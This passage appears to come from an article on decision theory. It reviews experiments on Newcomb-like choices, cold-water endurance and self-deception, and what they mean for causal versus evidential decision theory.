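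Participants in the online experiments also imagined waking up after the show with no memory of their decision, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A follower of CDT who trusts the machine should take the $1,000 but hope to learn that she refused it, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. Few people answered this way. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 who took the $1,000 also preferred to learn that they had taken it.

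If these people trusted the machine, they were hoping for news that they had missed a million dollars. They may simply have been endorsing the choice they had just made. But their answer also makes sense if they thought their choice was unrelated to what was in their account, because then the only news would be that they had an extra $1,000. So some of them may have ignored the correlation altogether, rather than accepting it but declining to act on it, as Lewis advised.

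### Whether the findings conflict

Sloman and Hagmayer worked on both kinds of experiment, and they can use the idea of vagueness to reconcile the results. Someone who picks one of two listed options can hardly deny choosing it, but someone who keeps her arm in cold water for 50 seconds instead of 40 can tell herself that the water just hurt less. On this view, people generally know that a deliberate choice is not evidence of its usual causes, and they treat graded effort as evidence only when they can hide the deliberate part from themselves. A person who cheats on a diagnosis in this way has to deny the effort because she relies on the same principle as someone who ignores the correlation.

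The evidence for this reconciliation comes mostly from one group of researchers, and explicit choices don't always fit the reconciliation. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe an unpublished study by Dhar and Wertenbroch on virtuous goods, such as apples, and tempting ones, such as cookies. People would pay relatively more for a virtuous good when the alternatives included tempting ones, so that choosing it said something about their self-control. They would pay relatively more for a tempting good when every option was tempting, so that choosing one revealed nothing. Choosing an apple over a cookie is an explicit choice, as is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

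A way of choosing isn't rational just because it is common. EDT's defenders could say that people who treat their choices as interventions are ignoring evidence, even if nearly everyone does it. CDT's defenders could likewise attribute near-universal one-boxing to confusing correlation with causation. The experiments do count against particular premises. The cold-water and skin studies make it risky to assume that an agent knows why she is acting, at least when she would rather not know.

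The shoppers may not have been deceiving themselves. Self-control works through decisions like choosing between an apple and a cookie, so a woman who picks the apple, knowing what she is doing, can still learn something about how much self-control she has. By contrast, a student who knowingly forces her arm to stay in the water learns nothing about her heart.
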